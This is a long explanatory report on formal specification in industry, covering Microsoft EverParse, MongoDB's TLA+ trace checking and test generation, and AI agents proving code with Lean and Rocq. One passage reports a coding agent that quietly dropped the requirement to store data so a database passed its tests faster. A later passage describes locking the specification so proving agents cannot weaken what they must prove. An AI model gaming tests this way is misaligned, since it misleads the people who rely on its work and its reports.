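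Some of the protocols were Microsoft's own and had changed over many years, so the authors could not just copy a standard into the descriptions and had to discover what the messages really looked like. One format had originally allowed padding between two fields, but the developers decided that padding was wasteful in messages where speed mattered, and the description now rejects any message that contains it. Another message type had such an intricate layout that the authors checked it with actions, which Swamy and colleagues acknowledge makes it harder to tell whether the description is correct.

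A separate security team reviewed the generated code before release, and random testing found no bugs in it. Several of the team's testing tools became ineffective because the new parsers rejected their malformed messages before they reached the code behind the parsers. The engineers have since used the format descriptions to help the tools produce valid messages. The parsers met Microsoft's requirement that they slow processing by no more than 2 percent. The head of the network virtualization team said that EverParse3D had let the team meet deadlines it would otherwise have missed. Swamy and colleagues don't publish a count of the old bugs that the new parsers removed, because Microsoft keeps the details of its security reviews private. According to slides presented to the IETF, a body that sets internet standards, EverParse code now checks every network packet that passes through Hyper-V,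 Microsoft's system for running virtual machines.

*Secure Parsing and Serializing with Separation Logic* (2025) moves beyond the flat packet formats of the Windows project to CBOR, a data format in which items can contain other items, and also covers CDDL, a notation that writers of internet standards already use to describe CBOR data. In *3DGen*, Fakhoury, Kuppe and colleagues (2024) use AI to help write the 3D descriptions. EverParse can still prove that the resulting C code matches such a description, but it takes a person or a set of example messages to establish that the description matches the intended format.

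## MongoDB: checking whether the code follows the TLA+ model

In 2020, engineers at MongoDB tried to match their logs to a TLA+ model and gave up, three years before Microsoft's CCF team began doing the same. MongoDB had used TLA+ since about 2015, according to the list of industrial uses that Lamport began, and by 2020 the engineers responsible for replication had specified several of the server's protocols. The specifications had helped them reproduce and fix bugs and design a new protocol for changing which servers belong to a group. They reviewed the specifications as they reviewed code and ran TLC on them continuously. But TLC checked each specification only against its own properties, so a change to the code could never make the check fail.

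*eXtreme Modelling in Practice* (Davis, Hirschhorn and Schvimer, 2020) describes two attempts to check whether MongoDB's code follows its TLA+ models. The title comes from a method that academics proposed in 2011, in which developers write several small specifications, each just before the code it describes, and then keep testing that the two agree. MongoDB's server, however, was already twelve years old and had hundreds of thousands of lines of code.

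Let M be the set of behaviours that the model allows and C the set that the code can produce. Trace checking tests whether C ⊆ M by recording what the code does and checking whether the model allows it. Test generation tests whether M ⊆ C by turning each behaviour taken from the model into a test that the code must pass. *Conformance Checking at MongoDB* (Davis, 2025) explains that both are hard to do completely. Trace checking covers only what happens during the recorded runs, while a generated test has to force the program through exactly the steps in the model. The engineers chose trace checking for the server because it can elect a new leader at any moment, which makes it hard to force through a set sequence of steps.

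### From log lines to model states

A MongoDB database usually runs on three servers. One of them, the leader, accepts writes and adds them to a log, which the others copy. A write is committed once a majority of the servers have it, and the newest committed write is called the commit point. The engineers picked a 345-line specification, RaftMongo, that models how servers learn the commit point. It describes each server by its role, its log, the newest commit point it knows and the number of the latest election it knows of, called the term. Its properties require that the servers never lose a committed write and that each eventually learns the newest commit point.

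Jesse Davis and Judah Schvimer set up the check in five steps:

1. They found the places in the C++ code that correspond to steps of the model and added a procedure there that logs the server's four values.
2. They ran existing tests with all three servers on one machine. Before each log entry, the server waited for the clock to reach the next millisecond, which helped put the events in a definite order.
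3. A script merged the three logs and sorted them by time.
4. Since a log entry describes only one server, the script rebuilt the state of all three. It began with a known state and updated it with each entry.
5. TLC checked whether the specification allowed every step in the resulting sequence.

Suppose server 1 is the leader in term 1, and server 2 then logs that it has become leader in term 2:

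| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State before | leader, term 1 | follower, term 1 | follower, term 1 |
| Log entry | – | leader, term 2 | – |
| State after | follower, term 1 | leader, term 2 | follower, term 1 |

The model allows only one leader at a time, but in the real system two leaders can briefly coexist. The script therefore made server 1 a follower, although server 1 had logged nothing. Davis later called this reconstruction "a lie".

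### Ten weeks on one specification

The engineers had hoped to check traces from 423 handwritten tests and 23 randomized test suites against all their specifications. They got as far as five handwritten tests and one randomized test, and only one of the five handwritten tests produced traces that passed.

Recording a consistent snapshot was the hardest part. A server had to log each change before any other server could see it. Otherwise a follower might log copying a write before the leader had logged the write. The logging procedure therefore had to hold several locks while it read the data. To avoid a deadlock, in which threads wait for each other forever, threads must take locks in a fixed order, say A, then B, then C. The code that makes a server the leader already held A and C when it called the logging procedure, which also needed B. Taking B at that point risked a deadlock, and releasing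 C first would have let other servers see the new leader before the change was logged.

The engineers got around this by reading a slightly old copy of the log, which the storage engine could supply without the lock. This worked because the specification allowed an old copy wherever they could not lock the current one. Solving these problems took about a month, and Davis worried that the changes had made the server too different from the real one for realistic testing.

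Other mismatches came from differences that the specification's writers had known about and accepted:

| In the model | In the code | What the engineers did |
|---|---|---|
| All servers share one election term | Each server learns of a new term at a different time | Rewrote the model |
| There is at most one leader | Two leaders can briefly coexist | Avoided tests in which this happened |
| A new server does not count towards a majority until it has finished its initial copy | It counted immediately | Changed the randomized test so that copying finished before any writes |
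| A new server copies the whole log | It copies only recent entries | Had the script add the missing entries |

The third row describes a real fault in the code, which the engineers already knew about. They had specified the correct behaviour and intended to repair the code later. Trace checking found the fault immediately, which suggests that the method works. But the violation came four steps into a trace of almost 2,700, and the rest went unchecked. The workaround in the last row carried a risk, because a mistake in the script could have hidden a bug in the server.

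To rewrite the model, the engineers added or changed 252 of its 345 lines. This increased the number of states from 42,034 to 371,368 and the model-checking time from two seconds to 14 minutes. The specification's writers had left out detail to make the design readable and quick to check, but trace checking required some of that detail.

The engineers spent four weeks on logging, three on the specification and three on the script. They had expected later specifications to take much less work. But the next one they considered, about locks inside a single server, shared no variables with RaftMongo, so they would have had to repeat most of the work, and they cancelled the project. CCF's team later needed nearly as long for its first protocol, but it had newer TLC features and was willing to make its model follow the code closely.

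### Tests for merging changes on phones

Max Hirschhorn ran the second experiment on Realm Sync, which synchronized MongoDB's database for mobile devices. Users could change data while offline, and the clients and the server later had to merge the changes in the same way. Both had run the same C++ code, but MongoDB was rewriting the server in Go, so the two versions could now merge changes differently.

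Suppose two clients start with the list 1, 2, 3. One changes the third item to 4 while the other deletes the second item. After the deletion, the item to change is in second place, so the software must adjust the first client's operation before applying it on the other device. Counting positions from zero, the rule is:

```
merge Erase(i) with Set(j, value):
  j = i:  discard the Set, because its item is gone
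  j > i:  apply Set(j - 1, value)
  j < i:  apply Set(j, value) unchanged
```

Both clients then end up with the list 1, 4. The six kinds of list operation needed 21 such rules, which took about 1,000 lines of C++.

Hirschhorn wrote the specification by copying the C++ code and converting it to TLA+ by hand. This took about 40 hours over two weeks and produced 795 lines. The main property was that all clients hold the same data once they have merged all their changes. TLC repeatedly caught copying mistakes.

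It also crashed when one client swapped two items and another moved an item, because the merge rule for this case called itself forever. Hirschhorn had copied this fault into the model from the C++ code. Extensive randomized testing of the mature product had missed it. The team left the swap operation out of the new server and began phasing it out of the old code.

The property alone was weak evidence about the code, because rules that always emptied the list would satisfy it. Hirschhorn therefore generated tests from the model:

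1. He limited the model to a list of three items and three clients, each performing one operation. Three clients were enough for a client to merge its change with both an earlier and a later one.
2. TLC explored this model and wrote out a graph of its 30,184 states.
3. A program of 755 lines, which took another two weeks to write, turned every path through the graph into a C++ test. Each test contained the starting list, the clients' operations, the adjusted operations and the expected final list.
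4. The test framework ran the real merging code and compared its results with the model's.

This gave 4,913 tests, which matches the number of combinations for three clients without the swap operation. Each client can set any of three items, insert at any of four positions, move an item in six ways, erase any of three items or clear the list. That makes 17 choices per client, and 17³ = 4,913.

| Tests of the merging code | Branches covered, out of 86 |
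|---|---|
| 36 handwritten tests | 18 (21%) |
| About 8 million runs of a random testing tool | 79 (92%) |
| 4,913 tests generated from the model | 86 (100%) |

All the generated tests passed, so the only bug found came from model checking. The tests showed that the model accurately copied the code, but finding a mistake present in both required checking the model against the property. Davis and colleagues attribute the success to the small, self-contained code, which had clear inputs and outputs, and to a model that followed it closely. MongoDB has since discontinued the product.

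### Testing the storage engine from outside

MongoDB's recent work on conformance avoids the snapshot problem by comparing only what a caller can see. In *Design and Modular Verification of Distributed Transactions in MongoDB*, Schultz and Demirbas (2025) specified how transactions work across many servers. They described WiredTiger, the storage engine on each server, in a separate part of the specification, about 332 lines long. For two keys, two transactions and three timestamps, they generated 87,143 tests that together reach every state of this part, counting states that differ only in the names of keys or transactions as the same. Each test calls WiredTiger and compares the values and error codes it returns with the model's. MongoDB's *Towards Model-based Verification of a Key-Value Storage Engine* (2026) reports that generating and running all the tests takes about 40 minutes.

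WiredTiger passed the final suite of generated tests, though these do not run several clients at once. Earlier disagreements between WiredTiger and the model had led Schultz and Demirbas to correct the model. They had assumed that a transaction could take a fixed copy of the data when it started. Suppose a transaction starts reading the data as of timestamp 3, and another then commits a write with timestamp 2. That write must be visible to the first transaction, even though it was not in the data at the start. When Schultz and Demirbas removed this correction from the model, TLC found a 27-step violation of MongoDB's promised guarantees.

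A newer tool, OmniLink, covers some of that concurrency. Hackett, Wrench and colleagues developed it with two MongoDB engineers, one of them Davis, and describe it in *Trace Validation of Unmodified Concurrent Systems with OmniLink* (2026). Its traces record what each call returned and when it started and ended, but not exactly when it took effect. TLC looks for an order of the calls that fits both these times and the model. Suppose one thread adds 1 to an empty queue while another adds 2, and a later call removes 2. The trace passes, because 2 may have entered first. If the next call also removes 2, no order fits and the trace fails.

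For WiredTiger, the developers reused the existing storage specification, changing only two lines but adding 265. Connecting the specification took one person-day, the program that makes random calls took a week and a half, and making long traces practical took another four days. This was much less than the ten weeks in 2020, but the problem was easier because WiredTiger runs on one machine and has a clear interface.

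OmniLink exposed two errors, both in the specification. The model did not let two transactions change the same key at the same timestamp, which WiredTiger allows. It also required transactions to commit in timestamp order, but WiredTiger lets them commit out of order when they change different keys. The 87,143 tests probably missed these errors because they cover only behaviours that the model allows, so they are poor at revealing that a model is too strict. OmniLink also found a previously unknown bug in the code of a search tree from university researchers, although the tree came with a formal proof of correctness.

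The 2020 experiment failed on the replication protocol, which remains harder to check. OmniLink depends on precise clocks, and Hackett and colleagues leave evaluating it on distributed systems to future work. TLC can now infer values missing from a log, but the result is meaningful only if the model is close enough to the code. Davis would now log network messages instead of the servers' internal state, and would correct the model or the code as soon as a mismatch appeared.

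AI has made writing the model easier. At MongoDB's first TLA+ workshop, only one or two people had begun modelling after a day and a half of teaching. Demirbas reports in *Our MongoDB TLA+ Workshop* (2026) that at the second, in May 2026, almost everyone began after less than two hours of teaching, with Claude Code handling the syntax. Most modelled part of a current project. The organizers also recommended deriving tests for the code from the model, but Demirbas reports no results from that step.

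### Keeping a specification true after its author leaves

Davis, Schultz and Demirbas, the specialists who wrote the recent storage specification, belong to a MongoDB research group that applies formal methods to database design. They specified code that already existed, and a specification of this kind can become wrong within a few weeks if the code changes.

*Yet more code conformance checking* (Maric, 2025) recounts a case at the Internet Computer, a blockchain platform, where Ognjen Maric usually wrote a TLA+ model from existing code and then went through it with the engineers responsible for that code. His model of a Bitcoin-backed token exposed a bug that could have cost millions. The engineers fixed the bug, and Maric confirmed the fix in the model. A couple of weeks later, somebody adding a feature accidentally reintroduced a variation of the bug. Maric had finished with the model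 and did not see the change. A manual security review caught the bug at the last minute.

Maric then added trace checks to the automatic builds for another part of the platform. During tests, the checks record the state before and after each step and determine whether the model allows that step. Because they handle each step separately, they can ignore what the surrounding system does between steps. Maric calls the method "just best-effort", and it covers only the steps that the tests exercise. But programmers who change the code no longer have to remember that a model exists.

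MongoDB's own replication engineers wrote RaftMongo and ran TLC on it continuously, yet it still differed from their code, so having the maintainers write the specification isn't enough. A check in every build has to run the code as well as the model. When the check fails, someone must decide whether the code or the model is wrong, so the maintainers need to be able to read the model even if a specialist wrote it.

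## Who writes the specification when AI agents write the proofs

At the companies described so far, people wrote nearly all the proofs, and proving usually took longer than specifying. In 2026, AI agents took over most of the proving in several large projects. This is relatively safe because a proof assistant rejects any invalid proof, as Kleppmann pointed out in *Prediction* (2025). But the agents still need a statement to prove. Depending on the project, it came from existing tests, existing code, a published standard, or a person who knew what the software was for.

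### Turning a fuzz test into a theorem

The largest of these projects is a collaboration between Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Theorem, a company that sells formal verification. Both companies have a commercial interest in the result. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

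The specifications came from fuzz tests. Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes, and Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this continuously for open-source software. A programmer first has to write a short function that passes the generated bytes to the library. For a library that reads XML documents, it could look like this:

```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
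    struct document *doc = parse_xml(data, size);
    if (doc != NULL) {
        assert(open_tags(doc) == 0);
        free_document(doc);
    }
    return 0;
}
```

The test doesn't state what the library should return for any particular document. Besides checking the assertion, it can only detect crashes.

The Russian technology site OpenNET describes how the project used such tests, in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). The method works roughly as follows:

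1. A compiler turns the library and its fuzz test into a program made of RISC-V instructions.
2. A tool converts the fuzz test into a formal specification of that program. Where the fuzzer tries a sample of inputs, the specification covers every input up to 64 MB.
3. Claude writes a proof for Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq, and Rocq checks it.

In words, the theorem amounts to this:

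```
for every input d smaller than 64 MB:
    the compiled program, run on d in the modelled machine,
    exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion
```

Testing a sample of inputs is far from checking all of them. A fuzzer that tried a billion different inputs would cover less than a quarter of the possible four-byte files.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports 239 fuzz tests, with several for some libraries. The proofs total about 180 million lines, more than 500 times as many as AWS wrote for the Nitro Isolation Engine. The proof for a program of 18,000 instructions took about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. Nobody will read these proofs, but a library's maintainer can read its fuzz test in a minute.

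Each specification therefore has several authors. Whoever wrote the fuzz test chose which functions to call and which assertions to include. The researchers supplied the general rule that a program must exit normally, and the model of the processor and Linux. Nobody had to decide what an XML library should do with a given document, so one rule could cover 123 libraries. AWS's developers had benefited from the same simplification when they wrote memory-safety contracts for C.

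### Bugs found, and bugs the theorems allow

A proof that a program never crashes cannot succeed if some input crashes it. OpenNET reports that the proof attempts exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and that Claude prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used XML library. These bugs are strong evidence that the theorems had practical value, because OSS-Fuzz had already tested the same libraries through the same entry points.

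The theorems assume no interference between threads, no loading of shared code while a program runs, and no hardware faults. They apply to RISC-V programs, whereas most servers and phones run Intel or ARM instructions. A compiler error or processor-specific code could make the version people use behave differently from the one Claude verified. The theorems also give no guarantee about functions that no fuzz test calls.

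A program can also exit normally after computing the wrong answer. Anthropic addressed this problem six weeks later in *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026). Logic bugs occur when software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work, and they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. The researchers tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest ones worked best. Any method that starts from tests has trouble with implicit rules, because nobody has written tests for them.

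Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards*, recounts an extreme case in which a coding agent made a database six times faster by quietly dropping the requirement to store data. The result passed every test. Converting those tests into theorems would not have caught this unless one of the theorems had required the data to survive.

Amazon has built a similar tool for evaluating code. Amazon Science's *BenchProofer* (2026) describes an open-source program that turns existing test suites into verification tasks, which catch faulty solutions that the tests alone would miss. Its specifications also start from what the test writers thought to check.

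Two smaller experiments in the Anthropic study covered more than crashes. In the first, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows RFC 1950, the published standard. As in Galois's work on HMAC, the standard existed before the proof and independently of the code.

The second experiment had no such standard. AI wrote a Rust interpreter for part of the Python programming language, with a Verus proof that it follows the semantics of CPython, the most widely used Python interpreter. The researchers ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both interpreters to check whether they behaved alike. The results agreed in 99.95 percent of cases and differed on about 850 programs. OpenNET describes these differences as known edge cases. As with AWS's authorization engine, only a comparison with the old program could test the specification.

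### When the code is the specification

Python's reference manual barely covers odd cases, so in practice CPython's behavior defines the language. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) therefore had AI agents take the specification from the code. An agent copies a C function into Lean line by line and tests the copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything. The function counts as finished when a second agent, which did not write the copy, has reviewed the work.

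One of these functions computes how many numbers there are from `lo` up to, but not including, `hi`, in steps of a given size. For a positive step, with division rounded down, it uses the formula

n = 1 + (hi − 1 − lo) / step

From 0 to 10 in steps of 3, this gives 1 + 9/3 = 4, for the numbers 0, 3, 6 and 9. The Lean copy contains the same formula and even imitates the way C's arithmetic wraps around past 2⁶⁴. But a faithful copy would also reproduce a wrong formula. To detect a mistake, an author needs a property that does not come from the formula, for example:

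lo + (n − 1) × step < hi ≤ lo + n × step

The last number must be below the limit and the next must be at or above it, as in the example, where 9 < 10 ≤ 12. Every proof about this function also assumes that the step is not zero, as does the C code.

By November 2026 the agents had finished 4,071 functions, about 16 percent of CPython, and had written 613,318 lines of Lean with 18,898 theorems and lemmas. They also produced 418 bug reports. Most of the bugs are small, but about 55 can crash Python or corrupt its memory when running ordinary Python code. Andrews and Zhang explain that writing a proof requires describing what happens in every odd case, such as when an object changes a dictionary while Python is looking up that object in it. Hirschhorn's copy of MongoDB's merge rules had exposed a bug in a similar way.

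An agent can recognize a crash as a bug without knowing what Python's designers intended. But when a function merely returns a strange result, CPython's developers have to decide whether to change it, because the copy records only what the code does now.

Category Labs' *AI-assisted formal verification of real C++ in the Monad execution client* (2026) gives further evidence that attempting a proof is useful in itself. The company found that leading AI models often missed bugs when asked to review its C++ code, but caught them when asked for Rocq proofs about the same code.

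In Syme's Lean Squad experiment from April 2026, by contrast, an agent found no implementation bugs, though it wrote 22 informal specifications and proved 443 theorems in about three weeks. The code may have been correct, or the theorems may have been too weak to reveal its bugs. It's impossible to tell which from the number of theorems. One way to find out would be to break the code deliberately and see which proofs fail, as Brooker did with his model of two-phase commit.

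Taking the specification from the code makes most sense when a change is supposed to preserve what the code does. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a tool for translating Rocq programs into Lean. For any source program, the tool generates a theorem that every valid translation must satisfy, and an AI model must supply both the translation and the proof. Here the original program is the right specification by definition. The company argues that much new software can be specified this way, because a new feature is often largely a transformation of existing ones. The company would benefit commercially if this were true, and the method doesn't help specify the part of a feature that is new.

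### lean-zip and the runtime beneath it

lean-zip's main theorem, that decompression restores whatever the library compressed, does not depend on how the library works. Anyone who uses compression would want this guarantee, and a reader can judge it without knowing Lean. Lorica names Kim Morrison as the project's leader, while kirancodes.me describes ten agents that built and proved the library autonomously. Either way, the requirement came from the purpose of compression and not from the code, so a mistake in the code could contradict it.

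The theorem alone doesn't guarantee that other programs can read the compressed data. For that, an author has to compare the code with the published format, as Claude did for the Linux kernel. Keles (2026) remarks in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people mean many different things by "formally verified". Proving that a compression library never crashes, that it restores everything it compresses and that it follows the standard takes three separate theorems.

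The fuzzing test of lean-zip shows how much such a theorem can leave uncovered. The tester removed the theorems and documentation before giving the code to a Claude agent, so that the agent would not give up on finding bugs in verified code. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours. Its most serious finding was a fault in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To hold n bytes of data, the runtime requested 24 + n bytes of memory. A 156-byte ZIP file can contain a false compressed size of 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes. The sum is then 2⁶⁴ + 23, which wraps around to 23, and the program reads the file into a block of 23 bytes.

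AWS's verifiers had found the same kind of overflow in C Common because they were verifying the code that computed the size. lean-zip's proofs, like all Lean proofs, assumed that the runtime was correct. The runtime fault affected every version of Lean 4 released up to then.

The other fault was in lean-zip's own code for reading archives. It tried to reserve as much memory as the size stated in the file, without checking that size. The ordinary `unzip` program first compares the stated size with the size of the file. Nobody had written any theorems about this part of the library, although it reads files from untrusted sources.

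### Properties that cannot fail

Experts led the work on lean-zip and took part in the Anthropic study, but beginners have started to use AI for specifications too. Wayne's *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* (March 2026) found the word "Claude" in 4 percent of the TLA+ specifications on GitHub. This is a rough measure of AI use, since a specification can mention Claude for other reasons and one written by AI may not mention it. Wayne takes this as a sign that many people had wanted to use formal methods but lacked the skills.

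The results were poor. Wayne examined a project in which computers exchange snapshots of security data, some of them signed. Its Alloy specification contains one rule and two checks, which amount to this:

```
canImport:  the policy allows unsigned snapshots
            or the snapshot is signed

check 1:    if the policy does not allow unsigned snapshots
            and the snapshot is not signed, then not canImport
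check 2:    if the snapshot is signed, then canImport
```

There are only four cases:

| Policy allows unsigned | Snapshot is signed | canImport | Check 1 | Check 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | holds | holds |
| no | yes | yes | holds | holds |
| yes | no | yes | holds | holds |
| yes | yes | yes | holds | holds |

The checks hold in every case because they repeat the definition of `canImport` in other words. They could reveal at most a typing mistake in that definition. The author had probably never run them, because the file lacked a line it needed to compile.

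The project's TLA+ specification has the same weakness. One step of the model both records that the program has detected an attack and sets the decision to "block". The property to check is that the decision is "block" whenever the program has detected an attack.

A more useful property for the snapshots would be that a computer never stores an unsigned snapshot while the policy forbids it. This property fails if the program checks an unsigned snapshot under a lenient policy, an administrator then tightens the policy, and the program stores the snapshot afterwards. The designer would learn something from that failure, but finding it requires separate steps for checking and storing, and the Alloy specification had no steps. Wayne sees the same problem in almost every specification that AI writes. AI produces obvious properties, which fail if someone forgot a condition, but seldom subtle ones,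 which fail because of concurrency or because of events several steps apart.

### What an experienced specifier obtained

Wayne contrasts the project with a TLA+ specification that Cheng Huang, the Microsoft engineering manager, also produced with AI. The system stores data in chunks, each with a version number, and the model keeps a log of events. One property applies to every pair of events in that log. If an event reads version v of a chunk, and an earlier event committed version w of the same chunk, then

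w ≤ v

A short log is enough to violate it:

| Event | Action | Chunk | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | commit | 7 | 1 |
| 2 | commit | 7 | 2 |
| 3 | read | 7 | 1 |

The read returns version 1 although version 2 was already there. This property depends on the whole history, so no single step of the model makes it true, and checking it can reveal a fault in the design. It doesn't fully describe a correct read, because a read of version 9, which nobody ever committed, would also satisfy it. An author needs another property to exclude that.

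Wayne offers two explanations for the difference: the AI model could draw on a complete existing specification of the system in P, and Huang was an expert. One example is not enough to separate them. Wayne also reports getting more interesting specifications out of AI than most clients do, but acknowledges benefiting, as a consultant, if people need experts. Expertise was not always enough, however, as Wayne could not get Claude to write a good liveness property while working with a client, even with explicit instructions.

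How much AI helps beginners depends on how much they still have to learn with it. If it reduces the practice they need from 80 hours to 20, many more people could write specifications. Wayne did not know whether the figure was closer to 20 or 75, and warned that the article might be out of date by June.

### After March 2026

AI models have improved since then. In September Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalize the company's software kit for building agents, mostly in Lean and sometimes in TLA+. A couple of short prompts produced 16 proposed fixes. Some were for race conditions, faults that appear only when steps happen in an unlucky order. Wayne's subtle properties are meant to catch bugs of this kind.

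Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, accept that the bugs were real but argue that such a run doesn't show that the code is correct, because each proof covers only the model and properties that the AI chose. Their employer, Runtime Verification, sells help with those choices, but AWS has no such commercial interest, and its experience with its authorization engine supports the argument.

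Cherny is experienced at directing AI. The best later evidence about ordinary engineers comes from MongoDB's workshop in May, where almost everyone started a model with Claude Code's help. But starting a model is easier than finding a property that might fail, and the published account includes no assessment of the properties participants wrote.

Specialists have begun to separate writing specifications from writing proofs. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind did this for Signal, the encrypted messaging service. One agent writes the specification in Lean under human guidance. After the specification is approved, a team of other agents works on the proofs without supervision. The system accepts a proof only if Lean checks it against the approved version, so a proving agent can't make its task easier by changing what it has to prove.

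The properties came from cryptographers, who had defined them long before. One is forward secrecy, which means someone who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages. Another is post-compromise security, which means a conversation becomes secret again some time after the keys are stolen. The proofs connect these properties to the machine code of Signal's own library, which nobody had to rewrite.

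Chaudhuri and colleagues count about 6.5 million lines of proof, although Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, give the figure as over three million. People have to trust about 26,000 lines, which contain the specifications and a description of the processor's instructions. That is one line for every 250 lines of proof by the larger count, but about fifteen times the length of Cedar's Lean model. An AI agent wrote the specifications, and proof checking could miss a mistake in any of the trusted lines.

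A smaller project, *libshrincs* (2026), has tried to make this reading manageable for people who don't know its proof language, Rocq. The project is a C implementation of part of a signature scheme proposed for Bitcoin, and language models wrote most of its proofs under human guidance. In a tutorial for reviewers, the developer directs them to the definitions of the scheme, the security property and the assumptions, and asks them to consider whether the theorem gives a useful bound. A security theorem typically puts an upper limit on the probability that an attacker can forge a signature. If that limit works out to more than 1, the theorem is true of every scheme, including a broken one, and is no more informative than the checks on `canImport`.

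## Costs, barriers and defects compared across the cases

Companies have published enough to compare sixteen specification projects led by people. A dash marks a figure missing from the published accounts.

| Case | Authors | Language | Time to learn | Time to write | Size in lines | Defects found | Tie to the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, six components, 2011–14 | Service engineers | TLA+, PlusCal | 2–3 weeks, with a first specification | Included | 102 to 939 each | 10 | None |
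| S3 consistency | S3 team with a specialist | P | – | – | – | "Several" | Separate checks of the code |
| ShardStore | Specialists, then service engineers | Rust | – | 21 specialist-months, with tests | 450, plus 8,422 of tests | 16 | Random tests |
| C Common | Specialist and interns, then developers | C | – | 24 weeks, with proofs | About 20 per harness | 83 | Model checking of the code |
| s2n | Contractor | Cryptol | – | 3 to 8 months per component, with proofs | 3 for the HMAC formula | 1 | Proof |
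| s2n-bignum | Specialists | HOL Light | – | – | – | – | Proof about machine code |
| Rust standard library | AWS staff and outsiders | Rust | – | – | 989 functions | No new vulnerability | Mostly model checking of the code |
| Cedar | Designers who are specialists | Dafny, then Lean | – | 6 months for the Lean version, with proofs | 1,673 | 25 | Random tests |
| Authorization engine | Specialists | Dafny | – | 2 months for a first draft | 11,570, with proofs | 20, all in the specification | Proof, then generated Java |
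| Nitro Isolation Engine | Specialists | Isabelle/HOL | – | – | 330,000, with proofs | – | Proof |
| Cosmos DB | Intern and specialist, with a database engineer | TLA+ | – | 2 person-months | 390 | 2 in documentation, 1 in another service | None |
| CCF | Developers and a specialist | TLA+ | 2-day workshop | – | 1,134 and 375 | 6 | Log checks |
| EverParse | Researchers and Windows developers | 3D | – | – | 5,026 | Withheld | Generated parser |
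| MongoDB replication | Service engineers | TLA+ | – | – | 345 | 1, already known | Log checks, abandoned |
| Realm Sync | MongoDB engineer | TLA+ | – | 40 hours | 795 | 1 | Generated tests |
| WiredTiger | Research specialists | TLA+ | – | – | 332 | At least 3, all in the specification | Generated tests, log checks |

Only Amazon's early TLA+ users reported how long the language took to learn. CCF's team gave the length of its workshop but not how long people needed afterwards. Half of the cases have a figure for writing time, but most of these figures include learning, tests or proofs. Only the authorization engine's first draft, Cosmos DB and Realm Sync have a figure for the specification alone.

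### Where the time goes

Hirschhorn wrote the Realm Sync specification at about 20 lines an hour. The Cosmos DB specification, also in TLA+, grew by little more than one line an hour, assuming a person-month of about 170 hours. Hirschhorn was copying rules from C++ code, whereas Hackett and Kuppe had to learn from documentation and a database engineer what Cosmos DB guarantees to its clients. The people and the systems differed too, but a gap this large suggests that deciding what a system should do takes much longer than writing it down. This also fits Cedar, where settling how to define dates took longer than extending SymCert to cover them.

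Advocates have long argued that specification needs only simple mathematics, which any practising engineer should know. After twelve years of research in the field, Donaldson (2026) finds in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* that writing specifications is harder than they claimed. Both sides can be right, because an author who knows the mathematics must still work out what the system should do. *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (Brugger, Denis and Müller, 2025) quotes a verification practitioner who called getting a programmer's intent out of the programmer's head "the bottleneck".

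The work continues after the first version. Donaldson cites the developers of the seL4 kernel, who needed about a person-year to re-verify it after adding one feature. Models without proofs take less work to change, but somebody has to notice that the code has changed. Bögli, Tsigkanos and Kehrer (2024), in *A Systematic Literature Review on a Decade of Industrial TLA+ Practice*, examined 16 papers in detail, and only three of them discussed an automatic link between the model and the product's code.

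### Three patterns of authorship

When a team is worried about a flaw in a protocol, the protocol's designer or a teammate usually writes the specification. Rath did this for DynamoDB. *Using TLA⁺ at Work* describes the same practice on the Azure DNS team, which its author had just joined in 2017. In Lamport's collection of industrial uses, Jason Gustafson describes doing the same for Kafka, which passes streams of data between programs. He found four cases in its replication protocol that could have lost data. These specifications are usually written in TLA+ or PlusCal and are a few hundred lines long, and often nothing connects them to the code. An error in such a protocol can destroy customers' data, and one engineer can check the design in a few weeks.

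AWS had specialists write the specifications for its cryptography, authorization engine and isolation engine, using languages built for proofs. In each case, one mistake could expose many customers, and the required behaviour changes slowly. Brooker and Desai consider proofs worth "the significant investment" at security boundaries such as authorization and virtualization. Practitioners elsewhere use similar criteria. In 22 of the 29 interviews that Brugger and colleagues analysed, the practitioner named the software's criticality as a key reason to verify it, and in 11 the practitioner said that verification needs well-defined requirements.

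Intel also used specialists, although they worked in TLA+. A mistake in a finished chip is expensive to correct, so a verification team modelled a new protocol for keeping processors' caches consistent before the engineers wrote the detailed hardware description. The team recorded 45 issues that needed special attention. According to a 2008 account that Lamport quotes, only one bug was later found in silicon in the areas the team had checked. The team missed it because of a wrong assumption about the environment, having accepted an unfounded claim that one piece of logic would never interact with certain protocols.

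Specialists started the specifications for ShardStore, C Common and CCF, and the product teams took them over because the code changed too often for a few specialists to follow. The specifications are kept with the code, and automatic builds check them. Those for ShardStore and C Common are written in the product's own programming language. Errors in these systems can be serious, but proving the whole product correct would have slowed development too much.

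Some cases fit none of these patterns neatly. The people who specified Cedar were both designers and specialists, and those who specified Cosmos DB had to question an engineer who knew the product. Companies also chose the author, the language and the subject together. Nobody asked service engineers to specify the authorization engine, so the cases can't show whether they could have done it.

### Barriers and the people who report them

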